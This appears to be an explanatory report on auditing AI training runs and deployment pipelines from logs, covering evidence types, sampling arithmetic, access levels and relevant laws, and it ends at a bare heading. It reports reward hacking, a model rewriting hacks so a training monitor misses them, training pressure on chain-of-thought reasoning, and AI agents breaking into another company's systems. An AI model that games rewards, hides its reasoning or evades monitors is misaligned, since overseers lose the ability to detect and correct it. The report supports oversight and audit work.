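# Auditing AI training runs and deployment pipelines from logs

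## Training runs, deployment pipelines and the records they leave

In an AI audit, people independent of an AI company examine its systems and practices. They check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet some standard, such as a law or the company's own safety policy. Auditors can test claims about the finished model, for instance that it refuses to help with weapons, by using it. Other claims concern the work behind the model, such as which data went into it, how much computation the training took, and whether anyone tested it before staff began to use it. That work is usually over before the audit begins, and only records of it remain, nearly all of which the company made and keeps.

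A *training run* is one continuous process of adjusting a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. A *deployment pipeline* is the steps and software between a trained model and its users: packaging, safety filters, system prompts (standing instructions that the company places before the user's input), routing and serving. Both produce *logs*, records that a system writes automatically as it works. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists audits of training design and of deployment among five kinds of AI audit, along with tests of the system itself, security audits and governance audits.

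### One model from data to release

Frontier companies publish little about how they train their models, so the best example to follow is Olmo 3, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training, and the institute published the data, code, intermediate models and training logs along with the final weights. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a more recent release of the same kind. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, which is modest by commercial standards, but commercial models go through broadly the same stages.

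The first stage is collecting and filtering text. The Olmo team assembled a cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources, and drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from it. This stage leaves data manifests, which list the files in the mix with their versions and proportions, and filtering logs, which record the rules the team applied and how much text those rules removed.

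In *pretraining*, the model processes the mix and predicts each next token. After every batch of about 8 million tokens, the software changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The team stopped the 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 690,000 updates. The job scheduler assigns chips to the work and records who started each job, when, and on how many chips. The version-control system keeps every change to the training code as a *commit*, with its author and time. The training program logs the error throughout the run, and engineers plot it as a loss curve. The program also saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights, at intervals so that the run can resume after a crash.

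A model's training history usually branches. For the next stage, on 100 billion tokens of more selectively chosen material, the Olmo team ran two jobs in parallel, merged the resulting weights and evaluated the results before choosing a checkpoint. A further stage adapted the model to long documents.

Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model trains on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the software shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. The records here include the tasks, the attempts, the scores and the grader inputs (the exact text the grader received). Grader inputs matter to an auditor because they show what the scores, and therefore the changes to the weights, were based on. If the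 grader received only the last line of each answer, the training rewarded good last lines, regardless of the written plan.

The Olmo team tried four learning rates (settings for how far each update moves the weights) when training its model on example answers. The four runs went in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, and the team then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming a checkpoint. Rejected candidates are also training runs, with their own scheduler entries and checkpoints, so a company that describes only the chosen candidate omits some of its training runs. After publishing the model, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, and the result became Olmo 3.1 Think.

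Olmo 3 went from there to public download. A commercial model usually goes through more steps. Staff and contractors run evaluations, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour), which leave prompts, outputs and scores. Employees often use the model before the public can. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want audits to cover this internal use, partly because a developer might deploy certain dangerous systems only internally, where tests of public products would miss them. The release process adds approvals, request tickets and committee minutes. After release, the serving system logs requests, infrastructure activity and security events, which the company keeps for as long as its retention rules specify. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) give a sample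 audit finding in which a company purged key conversation data under its standard retention rule before anyone had investigated an incident.

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of material that a company can open to auditors. Gomez and colleagues go through a model's life phase by phase and attach a test to each record; for committee minutes, the test is whether any deployment went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern in the minutes. The main records, by stage:

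| Stage | Records that software writes | Records that people write |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Data manifests, origin and transformation of each source, filtering logs | Privacy assessments, sourcing decisions |
| Pretraining | Scheduler entries, code commits, configuration files, loss curves, checkpoints | Architecture and training documents |
| Post-training | Tasks, attempts, grader inputs and scores, checkpoints of every candidate | Reasons for choosing one candidate |
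| Evaluation | Test prompts, outputs, scores | Red-team reports, summaries for management |
| Internal use | Access logs, logs of the model's actions | Permissions, incident reports |
| Release | Versions of the model, filters and system prompt | Release approvals, tickets, board minutes |
| Public serving | Requests, routing, security events | Incident reports, user complaints |

These records differ considerably in how precisely they show what happened. A record complete enough to repeat a run is a *training transcript*. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), for example, took an earlier and smaller Olmo model from its checkpoint at step 1,907,359 and independently ran the next stage of its training. The weights alone would not have been enough, so it also loaded the optimizer state (running averages that the update rule carries from one step to the next), used the same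 576 data files, and shuffled the data with the same random seed, 42. Each update used 512 consecutive pieces of the shuffled data, so anyone with the files and the seed can compute that update 10,000 used positions 5,119,488 to 5,119,999.

Published code is an unreliable record of what a company ran. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers disclose, has an item for releasing code that lets outsiders train and run the model. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes in setting out the criteria that this code need not match the code the company ran internally. An auditor therefore needs the commit that the job used.

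### Why nobody can watch a training run

An inspector can spot a missing cap by watching a bottling line, but can't tell by watching a data center whether a training run uses the declared data or data the company promised to leave out. With either dataset, the inspector would see the same chips multiplying large tables of numbers.

Scale makes training runs harder to observe directly. Pretraining the 32-billion Olmo model took about 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024. Each chip processed 1,960 tokens a second, so the full cluster processed about two million. Larger models need far more hardware. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of hardware faults, reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights on 16,000 chips. People can observe such a process only through instruments such as loss curves, dashboards or power meters.

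The company's own monitoring also misses things. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's figure of one hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 chips. Many failures also give no clear signal, as when a job hangs or the training drifts off its expected course. The most awkward kind for an auditor is silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong number and reports no error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) explains that such faults get past the hardware's error-correcting codes. It also reports experiments that injected faults into small models on a single chip and showed that a local fault can seriously corrupt training. *LLM-PRISM* reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training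 its Gemini models, but these figures cover only the cases that were noticed.

Even an honest log of a large run is therefore messy. At Meta's failure rate, a 54-day run would have about 470 failures, and a restart after a crash may repeat work done since the last checkpoint. These gaps and repetitions are not in themselves signs of concealment, but they make concealment harder to detect, as the Olmo figures show. At 1,960 tokens per second per chip, training on 5.5 trillion tokens needs about 780,000 chip-hours, but the run's calendar time implies about 977,000. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the slower pace to crashes and other engineering problems, and there is no reason to doubt them, but an outsider with only the totals could not distinguish the lost fifth from chip time spent on another model.

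### Documentary evidence and direct observation

A log is documentary evidence when the company controls the instrument that produces it and selects what to hand over. An auditor who relies on the log has to trust the instrument, the *authenticity* of the record (nobody altered it after the system wrote it) and the *completeness* of the set (the records cover everything within the audit's scope). *Direct observation* is evidence the auditor gets by being present during the work or by using an instrument the auditor controls.

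In practice, evidence can fall between documentary records and direct observation. Suppose an auditor wants to know which jobs ran on a company's cluster in March. If the company exports a spreadsheet and sends it, the evidence is purely documentary. If the auditor instead sits beside an engineer, chooses the dates, and watches the query run on the live scheduler, the company loses most of its chance to edit the answer. However, the entries are still old records, and the engineer may have opened only one of two clusters. With a personal read-only account, the auditor can also run queries the company didn't expect. A meter that the auditor installed on the cluster's power supply before March would give direct observation, but only of power use, which would show that the chips were busy but not what they were computing.

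Much current auditing relies on a company's answers about its records, without examining the records themselves. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models. According to Gomez and colleagues, the assurance rested mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions, and METR did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless count this review among the first audits to reach AAL-1, the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels they propose for grading how much confidence an audit supports. An auditor who has only a company's answers cannot check them against anything, even if they are careful and honest.

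### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

The usual terms for what an auditor may see come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). An auditor with *black-box access* can send inputs to a system and analyse the outputs. An auditor with *white-box access* can inspect the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an output. *Grey-box access* gives a partial view, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. *Outside-the-box access* covers material around the model, such as code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the company's own evaluations. Brundage and colleagues also include logs in this category. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning, or further training of the model, as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues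 class it as outside-the-box when the auditor can do it in a custom manner.

White-box access includes everything that black-box access offers. Outside-the-box access is separate, and an auditor can have plenty of it without being able to query the model. Each kind of access leaves some claims that an auditor cannot check. Someone with the complete weights can attack the model with far better tools than someone who can only query it, but cannot tell from the weights who approved the release or whether the company trained another model.

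In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that the resources that helped simulated auditors most depended on the task. The auditors were small neural networks trained on three audit tasks with varying depth of access, number of queries and network size. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Extra queries and computation helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a model treats two groups. The experiments did not vary logs or documentation, which Goyal and colleagues name as possible extensions, so how far good logs can make up for poor access to the model is still an open question.

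### Who audits today

The field is small and includes nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, commercial firms such as Irregular, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, and government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, developers took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended on their goodwill for access. Most evaluators had the same public access as any customer. They rarely if ever received training data or even basic documentation of training and deployment, and they usually had at most a few weeks to work, often only days.

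In 2026 discussion turned to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company for a period with nearly the same access as an employee. Actual investigations were more restricted. After autonomous agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the two sides had agreed on seven questions beforehand, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

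## Matching each claim to the evidence that could refute it

An auditor with limited time has to choose which records to request for each claim. A record is useful if it would look different were the claim false. For example, if a company claims that its engineers did not use a certain dataset, the data manifest could refute the claim by listing a file from that dataset. A written policy against using the dataset would read the same whether or not the engineers followed it, so it cannot refute the claim.

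### Three kinds of claim

Most claims about training and deployment take one of three forms: the company did something, such as run an evaluation before release; the company did not do something, such as train another model above a certain size; or something stayed true throughout a period, such as a safeguard being on.

Claims that the company did something are the easiest to support, because the act should have left a record. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model moving through research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each advance. An auditor would ask for the review required before internal deployment and compare its date with the access logs. If employees began using the model on Monday and the reviewers signed on Wednesday, the claim that the review came first is false. Repeating the evaluations on the same checkpoint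 would show whether the reported results are right, but not when the company first obtained them.

Claims that the company did not do something are much harder to verify. One unexplained job in the scheduler would refute the claim that no other large run took place, but clean records don't establish it, because an *undeclared run* appears in none of the records the auditor received. The auditor also has no run to repeat, and direct observation would have to cover every cluster the company can use, for the whole period. The main alternative is *compute accounting*, which compares the computation the company's chips could have done with the computation its records account for.

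A claim that something held throughout is also a negative claim, because it means no lapse occurred. But in this case the auditor can get a list of the occasions on which a lapse could have occurred, such as every training episode or every day of a deployment, and draw a random sample from it. One example would be a claim that OpenAI always followed its monitoring rule. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the capability of its Sol model. After 7 August 2026 it extended the rule to all tool use by its Astra model. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

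An auditor could sample episodes, look for the monitor's output on each, and check the times of the alerts. The monitor's computation use is a rough cross-check. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the inference computation it covers. The amount varies, but a week in which the monitor used far less would need an explanation. The auditor could also plant a harmless imitation of a violation and time the response, which would show that the monitor works on that day and for that kind of violation.

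What counts as a lapse depends on a claim's exact wording. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it monitored "most" deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. An unmonitored internal coding agent would refute that statement because it uses tools, but an unmonitored internal chatbot without tools would not.

| Claim | What a document can establish | What a re-performed test can establish | What direct observation can establish |
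|---|---|---|---|
| The company did it | A dated record exists and fits the other records | The reported result is reproducible | It happened on the occasion the auditor attended |
| The company did not do it | One stray entry refutes the claim; clean records prove little | Very little, because there is no work to repeat | It did not happen where and while the auditor's instruments ran |
| It held throughout | Lapses in the logged period, or an upper limit on how common they were | The safeguard works now, on the cases tried | It held during the visit |

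Some claims need to be split up before they fit the table. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post from November 2026, reprints four claims that Apollo Research will assess inside OpenAI. One is the negative claim that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. Another is that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. No log can settle this second claim, because there may never have been an attempt. Assessors can only provoke comparable behaviour in tests, measure how often the monitors catch it, and argue that real attempts would look similar.

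### How financial auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors follow written rules for weighing different kinds of evidence. In the United States, these are in AS 1105, *Audit Evidence*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The international counterpart is ISA 500. Both standards require evidence that is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable.

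Under the standards, evidence is more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly, when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, and when it is an original document rather than a copy. The company's own records are more reliable when the company has effective controls over them. This ranking carries over to AI audits fairly easily. For example, a bill that a cloud provider sends straight to the auditor is better evidence of computing use than the company's spreadsheet. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists write-once storage of agent transcripts among OpenAI's recommendations. Such storage is a control in the accounting sense because it makes later editing harder.

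AS 1105 also lists the procedures auditors use to collect evidence, including inspecting documents, observing work, asking questions, getting confirmation from third parties, and re-performing calculations or controls. Under the standard, asking the company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion about whether a control works. Observation covers only the time of the visit, and people may work differently while someone is watching. Even so, American auditors began routinely attending stock counts after the McKesson and Robbins fraud of the 1930s.

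Reliable evidence may still be irrelevant to the claim being tested. ISA 500 illustrates this with unpaid bills. To check whether a company has overstated what it owes, an auditor can start from the debts in its books and look for the invoice behind each. To check whether the company has understated what it owes, the auditor looks instead at later payments, suppliers' statements and goods received without an invoice, because the missing debts are not in the books. Similarly, checking declared training runs one by one tests what the company said about them, but a search for undeclared runs has to start from records the company did not produce for the auditor, such as chip purchases or electricity bills.

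### Worked example: graders and the chain of thought

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, their *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text matters for safety because it may contain things that training penalises in the answers, such as an intent to misbehave, which an automated monitor can then flag. If the graders in reinforcement learning also read the reasoning and lower the model's score for such content, the model may learn to leave it out while behaving as before.

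OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives early guidelines for documenting that a training run is safe. The Indian Express reports that under one guideline, automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

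A guideline describes what ought to happen, so an auditor first has to turn it into a claim that could be false. One such claim is that no automated grader received any text from the model's chain of thought at any point from the first update of a named training run to the last. "Grader" should cover programs as well as models. "Chain of thought" is harder to define, because a definition limited to the field set aside for reasoning could miss some of the model's reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the nonprofit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, suggests that Anthropic's models do not strongly separate that field from the answer and sometimes reason in the answer. If so, a grader that never received the reasoning field would still score some of the reasoning.

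Reinforcement learning uses many *environments*, each made up of a kind of task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a grader. Different teams often build these environments, so the records have to cover each one as well as the shared pipeline.

| Record | What it would show | Breach it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy and instructions to engineers | The rule existed and engineers had it | Any bug or misunderstanding |
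| Grader code and prompt templates, at the commit the job used | Whether the code passes the reasoning field to the grader | Separate scoring code in one environment; reasoning inside the answer |
| Random sample of grader inputs | The exact text that graders received | Breaches too rare for the sample; graders whose inputs nobody logged |
| Incident tickets and notes of changes during the run | Breaches the company found | Breaches the company did not find |
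| Sources and filters for the example answers used before reinforcement learning | Whether a filter selected examples by their reasoning | Pressure on the reasoning of an older model that wrote the examples |
| Scores before and after someone alters the reasoning | Whether the reasoning changes the reward | Weak effects, and effects that only rare content triggers |

The grader inputs are the strongest of these records because they would contain any breach. OpenAI's wording doesn't cover the example answers, but an auditor should still ask about them, because a model can pick up habits of reasoning from older models' transcripts even if no grader reads its own.

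The last row is a re-performed test that Redwood Research proposes. The tester picks recorded attempts at random, changes only the reasoning, and sends both versions to the grader. If the scores differ by more than the grader's ordinary variation, the reasoning is reaching the grader. The auditor has to run the grader from the commit used during the training run. Direct observation would mean copying the text that reaches the graders during a run. The company could hardly edit such a copy, but it would cover only the graders the auditor knew about, and nothing from before the auditor arrived.

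#### Breaches that developers found

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have found that their own training departed from such a policy. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its Claude Mythos Preview model, states that the company does not train against monitoring of the chain of thought, with two exceptions. Filters with access to the reasoning had screened some of the example answers, and a technical error gave scoring code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected environments involved operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

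Redwood describes two other cases at Anthropic. A separate error exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. During training of the earlier Opus 4, graders could also see the reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. Redwood credits METR and Anthropic with clarifying this. Redwood's author guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody had the job of checking all of them. He calls this speculation, but an auditor can still ask who is responsible for checking every environment.

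According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found its breach by building a system to detect training on the chain of thought automatically and running it over past training runs. The scan showed that graders in some of those runs had been able to read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes. The discovery therefore depended on OpenAI still having enough of the old records to scan.

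OpenAI also claimed that the exposure had done little harm, which needed different evidence. The company compared scores from graders that could read the reasoning with scores from graders that could not, and saw no easily measured difference. It also found that a measure of how well monitors can read the model had stayed fairly constant over the affected training. It re-ran the training for a smaller case, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the measure did not change, but it did not re-run GPT-5.4 Thinking.

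Redwood Research mostly accepted the conclusion and estimated that it removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have raised. Its main objection was that the comparison was not sensitive enough. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ slightly. A comparison with that much noise cannot rule out a 1% effect of the reasoning, and reinforcement learning at this scale might turn even a small effect into a learned habit. An auditor could therefore refute the claim that no grader received the reasoning by finding one grader input that contains it, but the claim of no harm would remain uncertain even after a large experiment.

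### The arithmetic of detection

An auditor who reads records finds a violation only if three things happen. The violation left a trace in the records supplied, the auditor's sample includes that trace, and the reader recognises it. The overall chance is the product:

chance of detection = chance of a trace × chance that the sample includes it × chance that the reader recognises it

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.95 and 0.9, the chance of detection is 0.51. Reading every record would raise the middle factor to 1, but the chance of detection only to 0.54. If better access instead raised the first factor to 0.9, the chance would be 0.77 with the same sample. In this example, asking for the records of the environments the company left out is therefore far more useful than reading the rest of the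 records it supplied.

A clean result should lower the auditor's suspicion according to how likely the search was to find a violation if one occurred. If the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion, and a search that would find a violation 51% of the time finds nothing, the suspicion should fall to about 5.1%. Reading everything and finding nothing would lower it to 4.9%.

The middle factor follows from a standard formula. Suppose d of N items are bad and the auditor examines n of them at random. Each draw misses with probability 1 − d/N, so the chance of missing all the bad items is about (1 − d/N)^n. If 1% are bad and the auditor examines 300, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, which gives 95% detection. The formula slightly overstates the chance of a miss because the auditor doesn't examine the same item twice. For 300 out of 10,000 items, the exact figure is 0.047. As a rule of thumb,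 95% detection takes a sample size of three divided by the share of bad items.

The cases at Anthropic and OpenAI show how quickly the sample grows as the breach becomes rarer:

| Share of items that are bad | Items needed for 95% detection | Chance that 100 items include a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's error in three models) | 36 | over 99.9% |
| 1.5% (the affected grader for GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 199 | 78% |
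| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | about 30,000 | 1% |
| 0.0015% (hypothetical, see below) | about 200,000 | 0.15% |

This supports Redwood Research's judgment that 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the 8% error, and that the rarer one would have been hard to spot. Redwood thinks one person should have been able to notice the larger error in the 4.6 models within a few hours. The bottom row comes from its review of OpenAI's case. Redwood imagines that a model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scored, and lost reward only in those episodes. That is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 0.0015% of all episodes (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times larger, apparently a slip). An auditor would need about 200 items to find the exposed grader, but about 200,000 to find a single case in which it lowered the model's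 reward.

The formula holds only if the auditor picks the items at random from the full list, so it gives no assurance about a sample the company picked. Auditors can do better than simple random sampling when they know how breaches cluster. Anthropic's 8% error was confined to certain kinds of environment, so checking a few inputs from every environment would have found it more reliably than checking the same total number from the whole pool. Redwood suggests checking the end of training more closely, because a small number of episodes there may have more influence on the finished model.

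Computers can now read every record, so the middle factor becomes 1 and only the other two remain. Some measurements of the last factor exist. Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on realistic *reward hacks*, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The component caught about 90% of them often enough that the company would have rated each a severe problem. It missed some hacks in which the model did only the part of the task that counted toward the score, one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it, and one that the model's instructions had described as permissible.

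Violations are harder to recognize when someone is hiding them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite records that the monitor had reliably caught, giving it up to 50 attempts and showing it the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the hacks then fell below the threshold for a severe problem. If an auditor's reader did equally badly, the recognition factor would fall from 0.9 to about 0.54 and the overall chance of detection to 0.31. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard for its own purposes because it does not train models against the monitor. The test is more realistic for an audit in which the company has a motive to hide something and knows how the auditor searches.

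People make recognition errors too. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its live environments for about a month and reviewed them all. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that over 10% had some problem, and that human reviewers had earlier dismissed some warnings of real problems as false alarms. Examining more items does not help much against this kind of error. More examples help a reader who overlooks bad items at random, but all of them will look normal to a reader who doesn't know that graders should never receive the reasoning. Redwood's estimate of 100 inputs likewise assumes that someone has told the inspector what to look for.

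### Reporting limits on scope

Financial auditors also have rules for what to report when they can't get the evidence they need. The main international standard is ISA 705, and the PCAOB's is AS 3105. If the missing evidence concerns a matter that is material (large enough to affect readers' decisions) but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, which says that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of that matter, which the auditor describes. If the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the auditor issues a *disclaimer of opinion*, stating that there was not enough evidence to form one. If the auditor does have the evidence and it shows that the accounts are seriously and pervasively wrong, the auditor issues an *adverse opinion*.

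The same terms can describe an audit of the claim that no grader saw chains of thought. If a company kept the grader inputs for all but one group of environments, and a proper sample of the rest was clean, the auditor could support the claim except for that group. If the company kept no grader inputs, the auditor should issue a disclaimer, however convincing the company's written policy is. If the sample contained chains of thought, the claim is false, and the auditor can report how common the breach was and where it occurred.

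Under AS 3105, auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit. In AI audits, the company under audit imposes nearly all the restrictions. Strictly applying the rule would therefore require auditors to disclaim an opinion on the most important questions in many published assessments.

Apollo's November 2026 terms with OpenAI partly provide for this kind of reporting. As thezvi quotes them, Apollo's two reports will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learned from employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses to vouch for it, Apollo can report the refusal. Financial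 auditors likewise collect signed statements from management, but under ISA 580 such statements are not enough on their own. Readers should therefore be able to tell which findings Apollo checked and which rest only on OpenAI's word.

Without such labels, readers have to decide how to treat the gaps. In its review of OpenAI's case, Redwood Research assessed the same records in three ways that differed only in how far the reader trusts the company. OpenAI's argument looks very reasonable if readers assume that everything undisclosed would support the company, somewhat weaker if they use only the evidence in front of them, and not convincing at all if they assume that the company selected its evidence to persuade them. Redwood's early access did reduce the gaps, because OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication.

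### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the company's systems, processes and risks as a whole. They should have correspondingly deeper access, which can include model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews.

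AAL-1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. It suits claims that the company did something, such as testing a model in a certain way. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, draws on more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risk across the company. It should be enough to test many claims that a safeguard held throughout, provided the company keeps honest records. AAL-3 removes further assumptions, but auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

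The gap between AAL-2 and AAL-4 matters most for claims that the company did not do something. An auditor at AAL-2 may see a lot about the declared runs but have no way to learn of an undeclared one. If the company moved the work to a separate cluster and left it out of the records, the chance of a trace is zero, which makes the product in the detection formula zero. An AAL-2 report can therefore support the claim that the auditor found no other run in the records examined, but not that no other run took place.

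Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse when those conditions fail. For the grader claim, one such condition would be that nobody has added an environment since the audit. Continuous automated checks could test that condition with little effort, while periodic reviews would cover matters that change more slowly, such as governance.

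In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and early trials. The closest thing to a trial so far began on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, about 24 person-months of work, whereas the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had 18 person-days in total.

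Apollo's team will see unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged, which is far more than most outside evaluators had a year earlier. But the published terms limit access to "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" data, and the assessors cannot tell from a selection what it leaves out. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The January judgment about the two highest levels still holds. A developer will now voluntarily grant deeper access, but that depends on an agreement whose terms the developer helped to write.

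## Securing access through law and contract

An outside auditor can see a company's records only if the law requires the company to open them or the company agrees to. At the end of 2026, almost all access to frontier AI companies depends on the company's agreement. Several new laws mention auditors or evaluators, but most govern what developers publish or who may act as an auditor.

### What the statutes grant

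The strongest powers are those the EU AI Act gives the European Commission, which has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for the documentation the Act requires the provider to keep, and for any further information needed to assess compliance. The provider risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

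Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself when the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). For the evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API (the interface other software uses to query a model) or other technical means, including source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

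Neither article provides for entry to premises or gives a private auditor any rights of its own. However, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf, and an auditor appointed this way would have much more leverage than one with an ordinary contract. The fine for incomplete answers also gives a provider a reason not to omit information. Under a voluntary agreement, the auditor would usually have to discover the omission and then complain about it.

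American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. Developers must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework and incident reports. Neither law entitles auditors to documents, model access or entry to a developer's premises.

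Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. A developer cannot undergo an audit without opening some records, so the duty implies access to documents. Auditors should still write model access and site visits into the engagement contract, because the general duty may not guarantee them.

California's SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills in September. The framework is based on a model that the policy nonprofit Fathom introduced in 2025, in which a government licenses private bodies to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A licence or registry entry shows that an auditor is qualified, but the auditor still needs the developer to grant access.

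The proposed FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would bring verification organisations into federal law. OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports that part of the bill.

| Law | Documents | Model access | Entry to premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Yes, for the Commission | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Source code, for the Commission or its experts | Yes, for the Commission or its experts | No |
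| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Implied by the duty to have an audit | Settle by contract | Settle by contract |
| California SB 53 | None for auditors; the public and the state receive reports | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None for auditors; the public and the state receive reports | No | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None without the developer's agreement | None without the developer's agreement | None without the developer's agreement |
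| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | None at present | None at present | None at present |

Governments can also obtain records by investigating or suing. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe of AI companies, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Courts and regulators can make companies hand over documents that no auditor could demand, but those documents go to the lawyers on the case, and an auditor can use them only once they become public.

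### The White House accord and the September pledges

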